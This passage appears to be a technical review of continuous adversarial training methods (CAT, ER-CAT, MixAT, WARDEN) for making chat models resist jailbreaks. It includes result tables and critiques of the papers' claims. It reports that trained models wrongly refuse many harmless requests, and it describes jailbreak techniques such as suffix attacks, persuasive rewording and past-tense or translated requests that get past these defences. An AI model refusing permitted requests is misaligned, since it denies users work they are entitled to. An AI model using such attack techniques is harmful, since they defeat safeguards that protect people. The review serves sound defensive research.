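Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a mathematical explanation of why shifted embeddings help against attacks made of text. They study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a new task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Their model is a linear transformer, a one-layer network without the usual nonlinear step in its attention mechanism. The argument has six steps:

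1. Each prompt contains N examples, consisting of inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, and one query. The labels follow a linear rule, y = w · x, with a new random w for every prompt. The model has to predict the query's label.
2. The model multiplies each input by a trainable matrix W, which plays the part of the embedding table.
3. In training, an adversary shifts the embedding of each example by up to ε to make the squared error as large as possible. The model learns to reduce that error.
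4. In testing, the adversary changes the last M inputs themselves, each by up to ρ. This stands for an attack that adds a suffix.
5. The training loss is too complicated to minimise exactly, so Fu and Wang replace it with a simpler loss that is never smaller, and solve that.
6. They then prove that the solution's error under the test attack is at most of the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) × Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant.

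The σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The training radius ε appears only in the denominator, so a larger radius makes the bound smaller. According to Fu and Wang, this explains why training on shifted embeddings protects against changes to the input.

In the simplest case, each input is one number with a variance of 1, W is a single weight σ, and the prompt has many examples. The solution predicts the correct label multiplied by σ² / (σ² + ε²), where ε is the radius of the shifts. With σ = 1, this factor is 1 without shifts, 0.8 at a radius of 0.5 and 0.5 at a radius of 1. The adversary's influence on the prediction shrinks by the same factor, so robustness comes from shrinkage, much as in ridge regression, and the clean predictions shrink too. With a very large radius, the model predicts almost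 zero for every query, which corresponds to a chat model that refuses every request.

### What the bound leaves open

The bound is too loose to distinguish such a useless model from a good one. Its constant equals the average squared label, or 1 in the simplest case. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 0.5 in that case, because Fu and Wang define the error as half the squared difference. Whatever the radius, the bound is therefore at least twice the error of a model that ignores its input. It is this loose because the proof discards the term that lowers the error when predictions agree with the correct labels. The theorem shows that the bound on the error falls as the radius grows, but not that the model stays accurate.

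The bound also depends on the embedding matrix after training, and the matrix may change with the radius. In the simplest case, doubling both σ and ε leaves the prediction unchanged. Miyato and colleagues normalised their embeddings to prevent this kind of rescaling. The theorem has no such constraint, so the benefit of a larger radius is clear only if the singular values stay about the same.

Real chat models differ from the theory in other ways. Their attackers add or replace whole tokens to get a specific harmful answer, whereas the theory's attacker tries to increase the squared error. Chat models are also trained on ordinary requests, which the theory leaves out. Fu and Wang argue that the settings are similar because both use a matrix to turn inputs into embeddings and train on shifted versions of those embeddings. This similarity makes the theorem a useful analogy and a source of ideas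 to test, but the theorem guarantees nothing about a real model.

### Evening out the embedding matrix

One testable idea concerns the singular values. Take a matrix with singular values of 3 and 1, and a radius of 1. The fraction in the bound is (81 + 1) / (1 + 1), or 41. If both values are 2, which has the same mean, it is (16 + 16) / (16 + 1), or 1.9. Fu and Wang therefore add a regulariser to CAT's loss that penalises uneven singular values:

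β × Σ(σᵢ − σ̄)²,

where σ̄ is their mean. They call the result ER-CAT. In their experiments it did reduce the largest singular value and raise the smallest, though they acknowledge that the spread may not have shrunk enough.

The tests covered six chat models and six attacks, four of which add a suffix. The attack columns in the table below show the success rate averaged over the six attacks. "Win rate" is the share of AlpacaEval comparisons that the chat model won, corrected for answer length.

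| Model | Attacks, original | Attacks, CAT | Attacks, ER-CAT | Win rate, original | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
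| Gemma 2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

CAT reduced the win rate on every model by 14 to 75 points, much more than the few points by which it usually lowers MMLU scores. Fu and Wang got these results after loosening CAT's loss cut-offs to preserve utility; with the original cut-offs, Vicuna's win rate was 23.6%. Their training also differs from the original in length and in which weights it updates, so the original training may not reduce win rates by exactly the same amounts.

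The attack figures are averages over five attempts per request. Under one suffix attack, the CAT version of Vicuna gave a harmful answer in 12.6% of attempts, but 31% of requests got a harmful answer in at least one of the five. The averages therefore understate the chance that an attacker who can keep trying will succeed.

ER-CAT's results varied by model. On Vicuna and Mistral it kept much more utility, but attacks succeeded slightly more often. On Llama 2 and Qwen it was more robust but had slightly lower utility. On Gemma the two methods were about equal, and on Llama 3.1 ER-CAT scored 16 points lower on utility and was no more robust. Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT offers a better trade-off, but they do not discuss the Llama 3.1 result.

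ER-CAT also gives the losses on harmful requests a weight of 0.1, while CAT gives them 0.5. The lower weight alone could explain why Vicuna and Mistral kept more of their utility under ER-CAT.

Fu and Wang's test of the regulariser's weight, β, was inconclusive. They varied β from 0.2 to 1.0 on two models and found no steady trend. At every setting, Vicuna's win rate stayed between 57% and 70%, well above CAT's 37%. They suggest that the optimiser partly cancels changes in β because it rescales each weight's gradient. But β multiplies only one part of the loss, so rescaling would cancel a change in β only if the regulariser already dominated the gradients of the embedding weights at β = 0.2.

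Alternatively, the regulariser may matter little, and the benefit may come from the lower weight on harmful requests. A run with that lower weight and β = 0 would distinguish the two explanations, but the experiments don't include one. The results also seem considerably noisy. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.6 increased one suffix attack's success on Vicuna from 16.4% to 30.0%, which is a larger difference than ER-CAT's biggest advantage over CAT on any single attack.

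### Adding real attack prompts

*MixAT* (2025) addresses CAT's weakness against thoroughly reworded requests, which small shifts to the original request's embeddings do not reach. It rewords half of the harmful requests with persuasion techniques, then shifts the embeddings of all of them as CAT does, so training also covers a small region around each reworded prompt.

The researchers count an attack on a request as successful if any of seven methods works, including simply asking. They also use XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to detect wrongful refusals. In the table, "simple" refers to the 40 harmless requests from the CAT study, and MT-Bench scores are again out of 10. The researchers retrained the CAT models themselves.

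| Model | Training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Simple answered | XSTest answered | Suffix attack | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | Original | 56.2% | 6.1 | 100% | 98.8% | 85% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 54.5% | 5.4 | 95% | 50.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | Rewording only | 56.4% | 5.4 | 97.5% | 94.0% | 55% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | MixAT | 55.8% | 5.4 | 97.5% | 74.0% | 12.5% | 15% |
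| Llama 3 8B | Original | 60.8% | 7.3 | 100% | 98.0% | 47.5% | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 58.0% | 6.6 | 65% | 48.4% | 7.5% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | LAT, released | 58.3% | 6.7 | 100% | 63.6% | 0% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT | 59.1% | 5.6 | 85% | 40.0% | 22.5% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Original | 77.7% | 8.5 | 100% | 99.2% | 70% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | CAT | 76.5% | 7.2 | 92.5% | 52.4% | 5% | 92.5% |
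| Qwen2.5 14B | MixAT | 75.6% | 6.2 | 90% | 40.4% | 5% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Original | 81.1% | 8.5 | 100% | 98.8% | 70% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | CAT | 79.7% | 7.2 | 92.5% | 42.0% | 12.5% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | MixAT | 80.7% | 7.0 | 90% | 47.2% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

MixAT is far more robust than CAT on all four models. It needs both reworded requests and embedding shifts. When Zephyr was trained on reworded requests alone, at least one attack succeeded on 77.5% of harmful requests. These rates come from 40 requests, so one request changes them by 2.5 points, but the differences are much too large to be due to chance.

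The researchers describe this as the best trade-off between robustness and utility, which is true if utility is measured by MMLU but not if it is measured by wrongful refusals. After MixAT, the three larger models refused more than half of the XSTest requests. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 14B refused more of them after MixAT than after CAT, and also scored about a point lower on MT-Bench. The problem hardly shows up on the 40 simple requests. After MixAT, Qwen2.5 14B answered 90% of those but only 40.4% of the XSTest requests.

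Results also depend on who trains the baseline. The released LAT version of Llama 3 had an overall attack success rate of 40%. When *MixAT* retrained it with the public code, the rate was 67.5%, though the retrained model answered more of the XSTest requests (84.4%). On Zephyr, *MixAT* found no LAT settings that improved robustness without clearly harming utility.

MixAT trains with LoRA, so developers can also adjust the model after training by multiplying the correction that LoRA adds to the fixed weights by a number λ. In tests on Zephyr, λ values between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of utility, while larger values led to many more refusals.

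Training Zephyr with MixAT cost about $11, compared with $20 for CAT and $192 for R2D2. MixAT was cheaper than CAT because it ran for 300 steps instead of 760, although each step took longer. Adding a few suffix attacks to the training data halved the overall attack success rate on Zephyr to 7.5%, but raised the cost to about $80 and lowered the share of XSTest requests answered to 56.4%.

### Giving hard examples more weight

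Zhang, Birrell and colleagues leave the shifts unchanged and alter how training combines the losses on different harmful requests. CAT, CAPO and MixAT take a plain average, in which many easy examples can hide a few that still fool the model. The new method, WARDEN, assumes a less favourable mixture of the same examples. It gives more weight to those with a high loss, but limits how far the mixture can move from equal weights, measured by the KL divergence. Apart from a constant that does not depend on the model's weights, the loss becomes

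τ × log(average of e^(loss/τ)),

where τ controls how strongly the method favours hard examples. Take two examples with losses of 1 and 3. When τ is 10, they get 45% and 55% of the weight, which is close to a plain average. When τ is 1, they get 12% and 88%. WARDEN either learns τ along with the model or recalculates it at every step.

The table shows the version with the lower attack success in each case. Attack success is an average over four kinds of attack: direct requests, jailbreak prompts written by people, automatically written jailbreak prompts, and suffixes.

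| Model | Base method | Attacks, before | Attacks, with WARDEN | Harmless answered, before | Harmless answered, with WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 7.5% | 3.9% | 90% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAPO | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | MixAT | 1.3% | 0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 10.0% | 5.6% | 100% | 95% |
| Mistral 7B | CAPO | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% |
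| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 10.6% | 6.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | CAPO | 0% | 0.1% | 85% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 6.3% | 0% | 100% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT | 3.1% | 1.3% | 90% | 100% |

The clearest success is CAPO on Mistral, where the attack success rate fell by more than half and refusals hardly changed. Zephyr with CAPO and Llama 3 with CAT also became more robust, but they wrongly refused many more harmless requests. With the other version of WARDEN, Llama 3 answered every harmless request, but attacks still succeeded 4.5% of the time. MMLU scores changed by less than two points in all these cases, so they could not be used to detect the wrongful refusals.

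Many of the smaller gains are within the variation between training runs. The released CAT version of Llama 3 had an attack success rate of 1.3% and answered 85% of 40 harmless requests. The version that Zhang, Birrell and colleagues retrained had a success rate of 6.3% and answered all 40. Another version, retrained for *MixAT*, answered only 65%. The comparisons with MixAT use only the released models as baselines, so part of the difference may come from retraining.

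The strength of the reweighting also has to be set carefully. On Mistral with CAPO, a fixed strength gave an average attack success rate of 53.6%, worse than the 44.1% without reweighting. Recalculating the strength at every step gave 20.6%.

CAT is weakest against attacks in which a model repeatedly rewords the request, and none of the four attacks does this. In the *MixAT* tests, the released CAT version of Zephyr complied with at most 5% of requests under these four kinds of attack, but with 40% or more under each of three rewording attacks. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to hard training examples does not guarantee protection against very different attacks.

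Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, note that simple attacks, such as putting a request in the past tense or translating it, can still defeat adversarially trained models. They attribute this to training data that covers too few of the ways people phrase requests. To produce more varied prompts and answers, they use a diffusion language model, which generates text by gradually refining it, and then apply continuous adversarial training to the results. They report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods.
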